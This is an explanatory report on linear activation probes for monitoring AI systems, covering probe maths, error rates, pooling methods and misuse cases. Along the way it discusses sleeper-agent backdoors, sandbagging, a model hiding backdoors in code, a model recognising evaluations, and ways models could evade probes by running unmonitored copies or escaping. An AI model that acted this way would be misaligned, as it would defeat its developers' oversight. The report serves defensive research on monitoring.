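# Linear probes for white-box control of AI systems, and why better probes could matter for safety

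## What are linear probes and white-box control?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and uses a weighted sum of them to score one property, such as whether an answer helps someone build a weapon or whether the model intends to deceive. White-box control is the wider practice of preventing harm by observing or changing what happens inside a model, and probes are among its simplest tools. Probes can help with safety only if a weighted sum is enough to detect the property, which has to be tested empirically.

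### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

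A transformer looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in:

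vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention result + feed-forward result

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

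An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers produces 50,000 activations, which the model computes whether or not a probe reads them. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a request can hold information about the whole request. A probe can read that one position, though monitors often combine readings from many tokens.

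### From activation to score

The formula for a linear probe is

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x. The product w·x is the sum of each entry of x multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and maps z = 0 to 0.5.

Suppose a model's activations have only three entries, and a probe has weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and constant b = −0.5. For the activation x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. Adding the constant gives 1.2, so the probe's score is sigmoid(1.2), or about 0.77. A different text produces the activation (0.5, 1.0, 2.0), whose weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.2. Adding the constant gives −0.7, for a score of about 0.33. A probe on a real model does the same calculation with thousands of entries, which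 takes very little computation compared with running the model.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and w·x measures how far an activation extends along it. Any part of the activation at right angles to w does not affect the score.

The weights come from texts that people or another model have labelled as having the property or not. A researcher runs the monitored model on these texts, records the activations and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression. The fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a suboptimal solution. Fitting the probe does not change the monitored model. An even simpler method sets w to the average activation of the positive cases minus that of the negative cases.

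The labels determine what the probe detects. If every harmful example in the training data mentions chemistry and no harmless one does, the probe may well detect chemistry rather than harm. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can also fit those examples by chance, so only its performance on texts it wasn't trained on is evidence that it works.

### Thresholds and errors

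To act on a probe's scores, an operator has to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that don't, so it equals one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three harmful texts with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one harmless text. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better probe, one that separates the two groups of scores more widely.

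Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six texts above make nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

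AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can make them look better than they would be in practice, because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily. That service needs a probe that catches many harmful cases while raising very few false alarms, and two probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many they catch under that constraint.

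### Why a weighted sum can work

The claim that a weighted sum of activations can detect something as abstract as deception needs justification. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, how far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are.

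The weak version has a good deal of support. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, collects findings that include directions for places, for dates and for the truth of statements across varied topics. The architecture may explain why. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, which is a set of weighted sums, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) points to another linear readout at the very end, where the model turns its last activation into scores for the next token. Information that later layers need is therefore useful to them in roughly the form a probe can read. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes linear structure to training, showing in a simplified mathematical model that learning to predict the next token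 is enough to produce it, whatever the architecture.

Lee and colleagues point out that the existing proofs about linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for properties including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. Why the structure is clearest in the middle is an open problem.

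The strong version is false, or at least has clear counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and no single direction measures position on a circle. A probe's accuracy also depends on which concept it is trained to detect. For example, in a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes trained to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The board was linearly readable, but not in the terms researchers first tried. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing.

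Another complication is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. The small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) often do this, so the features interfere with one another and a neuron may not match a single feature of the input. If large models do the same, which remains a hypothesis, their concept directions cannot all be at right angles, and a probe for one concept will respond slightly to others.

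Even a probe with perfect accuracy leaves open whether the model uses what the probe reads. One test is to erase the information and see what changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe a method called amnesic probing, which subtracts from an activation its component along the probe's direction:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

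In the three-number example, w·x is 1.7 and w·w is 1.96, so the method turns (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) into roughly (0.96, −1.35, 1.02). The weighted sum of the new activation is zero, so the probe can no longer detect what it detected before. If the model then does worse at a task, the erased information probably contributed to its performance on that task. If its performance doesn't change, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

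Explaining how a model works requires that causal test, but monitoring it doesn't, because an alarm that goes off at the right times is useful whatever the mechanism. Barez and colleagues accept detection as a proper use of probes for this reason, but they consider it improper to judge a model's safety from probe results. The two positions are compatible because an alarm is a reason to look closer, while the absence of one doesn't show that the model is safe. A probe that relies on something merely correlated with harm will also stop working when the correlation breaks. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear representation tied to a particular model, a location inside it, a concept and a set of data. Claims about a probe's accuracy should be tied to the same four things, and an operator who changes any of them needs to test the probe again.

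### History

Probes began as diagnostic tools. From about 2015, researchers used small classifiers to find out whether language-processing networks encoded features such as syntactic categories or sentence length. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied probes to image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without disturbing it. In one standard network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Another network had a deliberately awkward design, with 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. Its training appeared to succeed, but the probes showed that the bypassed half was doing nothing useful.

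Researchers first used probes for diagnosis and later for monitoring. In 2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. They took the difference between the model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. That direction distinguished the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But the behaviour had been planted, and the researchers suggested that triggered and ordinary activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Deception that arises without anyone planting it may be much harder to detect.

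### White-box control

AI safety researchers discuss probes as part of AI control, which is research on measures that should prevent harm even if a model is working against its developers. *Why we're working on white box control*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines white-box control as observing or altering what goes on inside a neural network to try to prevent harm from misaligned models. The institute contrasts this with black-box methods, which assess a model using its text and actions, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Examples of black-box monitors are a weaker model that reads a stronger model's output and a program that searches AI-written code for hidden backdoors.

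The institute argues for examining a model's internals because the text a model produces can mislead. A chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and future models may do much of their reasoning without words. The institute's team has concentrated on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This can look exactly like a genuine mistake.

Neel Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*, defines white-box control more broadly. Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies model internals, includes any attempt to help with control that "actually acknowledges the existence of activations and parameters". (Parameters are the fixed numbers a model acquires in training.) By this definition, the method need not involve understanding the model, so a probe qualifies even if nobody can explain why it works.

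Nanda also warned against choosing white-box methods because they feel safer or more robust. If a probe holds up better than a text monitor on unfamiliar data, an experiment should be able to show it. When asked for a five-second answer on whether a very simple probe would work, he said "60% yes" and agreed that this was not high assurance. He had said at the outset that he did not work on control, so the number is a quick guess from an expert on probes, not a forecast about any particular system.

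Both definitions cover observing activations and changing them. Observing means computing a score from the activations without changing them. A person or another program then decides whether to block the answer, check further or do nothing. Changing means editing the activations while the model runs. For example, adding a multiple of a direction can push the model's behaviour towards a concept. This is called steering, and researchers have used one such direction to make models refuse more or fewer requests. The same vector w can in principle be used for both observing and changing, but the risks differ. A faulty observation causes a false alarm or misses a problem, while a faulty edit changes the model's behaviour and may affect concepts it wasn't meant to change. From here on, this report covers only observing.

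The harm can come from misuse or misalignment. Misuse is a person using a model to cause harm, for example by getting it to explain how to make a weapon. The model may be doing just what the user asks, and the danger often shows in the text. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Such a model might write text that looks harmless because it is trying to avoid detection. The institute's definition mentions only misaligned models, but the probe formula is the same in both cases. The labels are obtained differently. For misuse, people can write or collect harmful requests and sort them by reading. For misalignment, researchers usually have to induce the bad behaviour first, by instruction or by training, and hope that misalignment that arises on its own would look similar inside the model.

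## How could better probes help prevent a catastrophe?

A probe produces a score, and a score on its own prevents nothing. A probe can prevent harm only if six things are true:

- The harmful activity leaves a trace in the monitored model's activations.
- The probe can read that trace.
- The probe is cheap enough to run on all traffic.
- An alarm leads to a response, such as a block, a second check, human review or a ban.
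- The response comes before the harm does.
- Adversaries do not adapt faster than the defence improves.

If each of these held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. A better probe helps most with reading the trace. It also helps with responding, because an operator can act faster and more firmly on alarms that are usually right. But it can't help when there is no trace to read, or stop a banned user from opening a new account.

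### The evidence of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five operations involving biology and six involving conventional weapons. One group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

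Cyberattacks are a larger category. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic rated the accounts itself, and they are not a random sample. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

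None of this amounts to a catastrophe. In the biology cases, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm or that Claude has made an attack imminent. But the company has become less confident in its models' limits. Tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) quotes a similar assessment from Google, which found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with some stages of some routes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

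### A user seeking help with a weapon

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider current training methods too fragile to rely on. Developers therefore also monitor what users ask.

A probe can probably detect the subject of a request, because the model has to represent the subject to give a useful answer, but it may not be able to detect the user's purpose. Identical conversations produce identical activations, whoever is typing, so no probe can tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons developer who asks the same questions. Anthropic has had this problem with its own classifiers. In two of its biology cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins with largely therapeutic aims, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from learning to make known weapons,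 not to judge new compounds that could become either a drug or a poison. The company concluded that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in such fields, and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

How much traffic a developer can check depends on cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that screening a larger Claude model with a smaller one added about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. Kramár and colleagues put the extra cost at up to 100% if the screening model is as capable as the one it screens. Cunningham and colleagues assume an extra cost of 0.1% for their cheapest probes, which reuse the model's own activations. This figure is illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

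An alarm can trigger several responses. Software can block the answer, which is what Kramár and colleagues mean by a "misuse mitigation" that is set off when a score exceeds the threshold. It can also pass uncertain cases to a more expensive classifier, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes, and the savings from a cheap probe can pay for a stronger second check or for human reviewers. A slower response deals with the user rather than the message. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is behind it, bans the accounts and uses what it learned to strengthen the safeguards.

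One of the biology cases went through nearly all of these steps. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and the platform's developer set it up to send requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic does not specify whether the classifier was a probe, but even a perfect probe would not have stopped the researchers from using those other models.

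A block also stops a request before the model has given any help with it, whereas a ban usually comes after the model has given some. In the Yemen case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude by the time it was banned. A block can be useful even if nobody identifies the user. Another researcher, who was planning work on avian influenza, could use only Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judges that the help this researcher received was limited and mainly clerical.

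The evidence is weakest on how probes perform against attackers who adapt to them. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on attacks by red-teamers who had been targeting other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to defeat them. Kramár and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, and report that their improvements to probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of these attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes with Gemini. That is sensible if most people who misuse a model are not skilled attackers, but one skilled attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

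### A model acting against its developer

Suppose a company uses a model to write its software, and the model hides a backdoor in the code. A probe can detect this only if the model represents what it is doing. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) explicitly assume that an intentionally misaligned model forms coherent, detectable representations of its state and goals, possibly including an intent to deceive. They consider this plausible but note that researchers disagree about it. One reason for doubt is the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not think about deception until it has an opportunity to act, just as a factory cleaning robot need not plan for finding itself in a jungle. This is a serious problem for anyone who inspects a model before release, but less serious for a probe that runs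 all the time, because the model only needs to represent the deception when it acts.

Training such a probe is harder than training one for weapons requests, because confirmed examples of misalignment may be very rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this shortage with two tasks, detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers given under pressure. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. The gain from extra negatives when positives are scarce is encouraging for developers, who will have huge numbers of harmless examples. But spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi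 and Heimersheim warn that success in detecting it doesn't guarantee success with complex forms of misalignment.

Running a probe on all traffic also gives less protection here than it does against misuse. *The Case for White Box Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model could evade its probes by starting an unmonitored copy of itself or escaping from the company's computers. Detecting this requires ordinary computer security, such as watching for unexplained use of processors and networks.

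The response to an alarm also has to be different, because a company can't simply ban a model it depends on. It can stop the action, have someone inspect the code or withdraw the model. Withdrawing it would be expensive, so the people responsible would want good evidence. A commenter on Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, who works on AI control, doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince others that it is deceptive. A probe's score gives them little to examine. But if the alarm leads an engineer to the backdoor, the company has evidence that anyone can check, and the score's persuasiveness no longer matters much.

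A model that can run commands could do serious damage with a single command, and a reviewer who reads the logs the next morning would be too late to prevent it. Probes can score each token as the model produces it, so software could halt the model before it finishes writing the command.

A model might adapt to a probe without trying to defeat it. If developers train the model until the alarms stop, it may learn to represent deception in a way the probe can't read, rather than learn to stop deceiving. But because every copy of the model has the same parameters, a single confirmed case of deception gives developers reason to distrust all the copies. They lack this advantage with human users, since one user's misuse tells them much less about other users.

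### Why false alarms matter so much

Harmful exchanges are rare. Cunningham and colleagues assume that they make up a negligible share of real traffic, and this has a large effect on what an alarm means. Suppose that a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and that its probe has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The probe catches 90 of the harmful exchanges. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. This last figure is called precision, and the general formula is

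precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, here 1 in 100,000.

When p is this small, the false positive rate matters far more to precision than the true positive rate does. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.3%. A second check can also help. Suppose it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones:

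| System | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a 0.1% false positive rate | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Probe with a 0.01% false positive rate | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| The 0.1% probe and a second check | about 85 | about 100 | 46% |
| The 0.01% probe and a second check | about 85 | about 10 | 90% |

These differences determine which responses are practical. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the 0.1% probe creates about 840 hours of work on its own, and about 15 hours with the second check. Banning a user after every alarm from the 0.1% probe would punish about 110 innocent people for each guilty one, whereas sending the same alarms to another program would barely affect them.

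The table optimistically assumes that the second check performs equally well on whatever the probe sends it. The probe's false alarms are likely to be the harmless exchanges that most resemble harmful ones, and a second check that makes the same mistakes as the probe would remove few of them. However, in some of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a classifier that uses little compute followed by one that uses more did slightly better than the second alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. They add that this may not hold against attackers, because a request that gets past the first classifier never reaches the second.

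Ordinary AUROC gives such low false positive rates little weight. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and false positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. Cunningham and colleagues instead use log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

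Suppose two probes are equally good except at false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, where one catches 60% of harmful cases and the other 20%. Their ordinary AUROCs differ by less than 0.004. If the false positive axis is logarithmic and scaled to a length of 1, the areas under their curves differ by 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates at a single false positive rate was too noisy.

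Even log-space AUROC, as they define it, doesn't cover false positive rates below 0.1%, the rate that produced 10,000 false alarms in the example. Measuring lower rates takes a lot of data. In a test with 10,000 harmless texts, a probe with a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise one false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

### Repeated attempts

Building a weapon or sabotaging a company usually takes more than one exchange, so a monitor may get several chances. If a probe detects 20% of harmful exchanges and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises at least one alarm over ten harmful exchanges is

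1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A weak probe could then be quite useful against someone who needs a lot of help. But if the errors are fully correlated, the probe misses all ten exchanges whenever it misses one, so the chance of an alarm is still 20%.

Real cases will fall between the two. Ten requests from the same person about the same project, in the same style, will probably produce similar activations, so whatever hides one from a probe may hide the rest. The same is true of ten copies of one model doing the same task. In Anthropic's weapons cases, the work was also spread over many sessions, so no single session revealed its full purpose. A probe that scores each session separately could miss them all. Anthropic argues that detecting such activity requires information about accounts and institutions as well as individual messages.

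False alarms accumulate too. At a false positive rate of 0.1% with independent errors, a harmless user who has 1,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. An operator could instead act only when a user sets off two alarms within ten exchanges. Over ten exchanges, this rule would catch 62% of the harmful users in the example above, compared with 89% for a single alarm, but the share of harmless users flagged would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22,000. These figures also assume independent errors, and a biologist who studies dangerous viruses for good reasons might set off the probe every day.

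### The pragmatic case

Interpretability researchers study how models work by looking at what happens inside them. For years, many hoped to reverse-engineer models almost completely, perhaps well enough to prove that a model contained no deception. The pragmatic case for probes starts from giving up that goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that Nanda's team now picks an outcome that would make advanced AI safer, then looks for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards it. The team counts a method as useful only if it improves performance on such a task.

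His favourite example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared perfectly aligned in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from its activations while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test. The researchers didn't need a detailed understanding of the model to do this.

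Nanda's team reached a similar view from its work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features without labelled examples. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods such as linear probes and steering did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes similarly disappointing attempts to detect lies using maps of a model's features. Monitoring usually starts from a known concept, so these results favour probes. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective.

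In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expects that no current line of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems. He wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a much bigger hope, that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Kramár and colleagues' results against adaptive attacks don't suggest that probes are close to this.

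### The sceptical case

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, broadly attacks the idea that interpretability will make AI safe. Its author says the claims are deliberately strong, to provoke discussion. The main claim is that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, it is "probably better to do it without it". If Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, the author would expect the discovery to have come mostly from ordinary prompting.

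The essay expresses particular doubt about finding deception by looking inside a model. On Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, only the top two levels would help against deceptive models, and the author judged that the field had reached level two. The author considers it more promising to study deception in small artificial examples, test models with adversarial inputs and prevent deception from arising. Progress in interpretability could also do harm by helping developers build more powerful systems.

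The author is most confident in criticising "enumerative safety", the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising danger. The most important harmful properties, such as the ability to hack or manipulate, involve many features working together, and a system could be deceptive even if no single part of it was.

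The criticism of enumerative safety mostly doesn't apply to monitoring probes, because developers choose the one property each probe should detect and can test the probe on labelled examples. But harm that emerges from many harmless-looking steps is hard for probes to detect too, as the weapons cases suggest. The claim that other methods would do better applies directly, since a text-only classifier might catch the same exchanges. Within the control field, a commenter on *The Case for White Box Control* also says it isn't obvious that probes will be more reliable than monitoring by a weaker, trusted model, and expects developers to need both.

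The pragmatists accept much of this criticism, including the point that complete reverse engineering has not delivered. They also demand evidence from proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls this approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging tools such as probes by a chosen downstream metric. The choice of metric is a weak point for probes, as the gap between ordinary and log-space AUROC shows.

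## How are probes built to monitor a live system?

The probe formula turns one activation into one score, but a live conversation can contain thousands of tokens and may turn harmful at any point. Developers building a monitor have to decide which activations to read, how to combine many readings into one score, and which scores should trigger a response. Much of the published detail comes from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have run probes on real traffic to detect misuse.

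### Labelling conversations

Developers often use language models to write the labelled conversations used to train probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote the prompts by following a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content, and the researchers then varied the wording, format and language. Kramár and colleagues used about 3,200 prompts, which combined ordinary traffic with attack requests that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled.

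Generated text can make a probe's task too easy if a few telltale words reveal the right label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, describes this problem in the first batch of "high-stakes" messages they had GPT-4o write, meaning messages where a bad answer could have serious consequences. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also asked it to rate each message's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10, and dropped messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or confidence below 8. Finally, they trained a crude classifier based only on which words a message contained, and used it to remove messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial", though some giveaway phrasing remained.

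Dropping ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable, but the deployed monitor will still have to classify them. The harmless examples should therefore include hard negatives, which closely resemble harmful cases. In Kramár and colleagues' data, these include requests to explain a famous data breach and to check code for vulnerabilities. Without such examples, a probe could separate harmful from harmless examples by detecting whether they are about cybersecurity.

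### Collecting activations

The activations used to train a probe have to come from the model it will monitor, because another model will generally represent the same concept along a different direction.

The recordings can be very large. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 entries (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). At two bytes per entry, the activations from 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each take up about 108 gigabytes for one layer and 6.7 terabytes for all 62.

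This explains why developers give different advice about storing activations. Kramár and colleagues read one layer and recommend saving its activations to disk, so that researchers can try many probe designs without running the model again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer, and the team found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage. Because fitting a linear probe takes little computation, they could test several designs on each new batch of activations.

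### Choosing layers

McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They chose it by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data, fitting probes on the rest and comparing layers on the part held back. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. Both choices fit the finding that linear structure is often clearest in the middle layers. However, in early experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, probes worked well all the way to the final layer, so the choice of layer probably matters more for some models and properties than for others.

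Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid choosing by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. For a token t in a model with L layers, the probe computes

z_t = w₁·x_{t,1} + w₂·x_{t,2} + … + w_L·x_{t,L} + b

where x_{t,1} is the token's activation at layer 1 and w₁ is the list of weights for that layer. This is still a single weighted sum. Using fewer layers made their probe worse. But an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would have 333,312 weights instead of 5,376, which gives it more ways to fit a small training set by chance.

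### Combining many tokens into one score

The logit z_t is the value a probe computes for token t before applying the sigmoid. A positive logit counts towards "harmful". A conversation of T tokens has T logits, and the simplest way to get one score is to keep only the last, z_T. The last token's activation can reflect the whole text, but it may not contain the information the probe needs.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to guarantee this by ending the prompt with a question about whether it was a request for harmful biological information, and reading the activation there. The main model must process the extra tokens, which raises the monitor's compute from 0.1% of the model's to 3% in their illustrative figures.

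Mean pooling uses every token equally:

score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T

Averaging the logits gives the same result as averaging the activations and applying the weights once, so a developer can store one vector per conversation for training. Scoring each token separately lets researchers see which words raised the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses mean pooling this way to draw heat maps of text and compares it with last-token and attention pooling.

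An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight:

E_t = α z_t + (1 − α) E_{t−1}, with E₀ = 0

score = the largest E_t in the conversation

The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest token. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used 0.5. They trained their probes with mean pooling and switched to the moving average only when running them.

The maximum of rolling means instead averages the last n logits at each position and keeps the highest average:

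R_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−n+1}) / n

score = the largest R_t in the conversation

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has a query vector q, which determines each token's weight, and a value vector v, which determines what the token contributes:

score = Σ_t exp(q·y_t) (v·y_t) / Σ_t exp(q·y_t)

In McKenzie and colleagues' version, y_t is the activation x_t. In Kramár and colleagues' version, y_t is the output of a small neural network that takes x_t as input and has two layers of 100 units each. Kramár and colleagues also use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up the heads' scores. Different heads can learn to respond to different signs of harm.

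Kramár and colleagues also introduced MultiMax, which drops the weighted average and takes the highest value for each head h:

score = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Their final choice for further experiments combines the attention probe with rolling windows. Within each window of ten tokens, it computes an attention-weighted average:

A_t = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j), where j runs from t − 9 to t

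The score is the largest A_t. By default this design has ten heads.

Only last-token and mean pooling, applied to logits, are strictly linear, meaning that the final score before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of activations. Each E_t and R_t is also a weighted sum, but taking the largest is not linear, because the activations determine which one is used. A probe that takes the largest still scores each token along a single direction w. Attention probes are further from linear because their weights depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probes combine a maximum with a nonlinear neural network. So a claim about what "linear probes" can do may rest on a probe that is linear only for each token, or not linear at all.

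### How long conversations hide short passages

The method of combining tokens matters most when only a small part of a long text is harmful. Suppose that a prompt has 10,000 tokens. A probe gives 20 consecutive harmful tokens a logit of +6 and every other token a logit of −1. The mean is

(9,980 × (−1) + 20 × 6) / 10,000 = −0.986

which is almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt. The probe has detected the harmful passage very clearly, and averaging has hidden it. To bring the mean up to 0, a seventh of the prompt, or about 1,430 tokens, would have to be at +6. In a prompt of only 100 tokens, the same 20 harmful tokens would give a mean of +0.4, so a developer who tests only short prompts may never notice the problem.

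A rolling mean of ten tokens solves this. Some windows lie entirely inside the harmful passage, so the maximum is +6 however long the prompt is. A moving average with α = 0.5 also gets very close to +6 within the 20 tokens.

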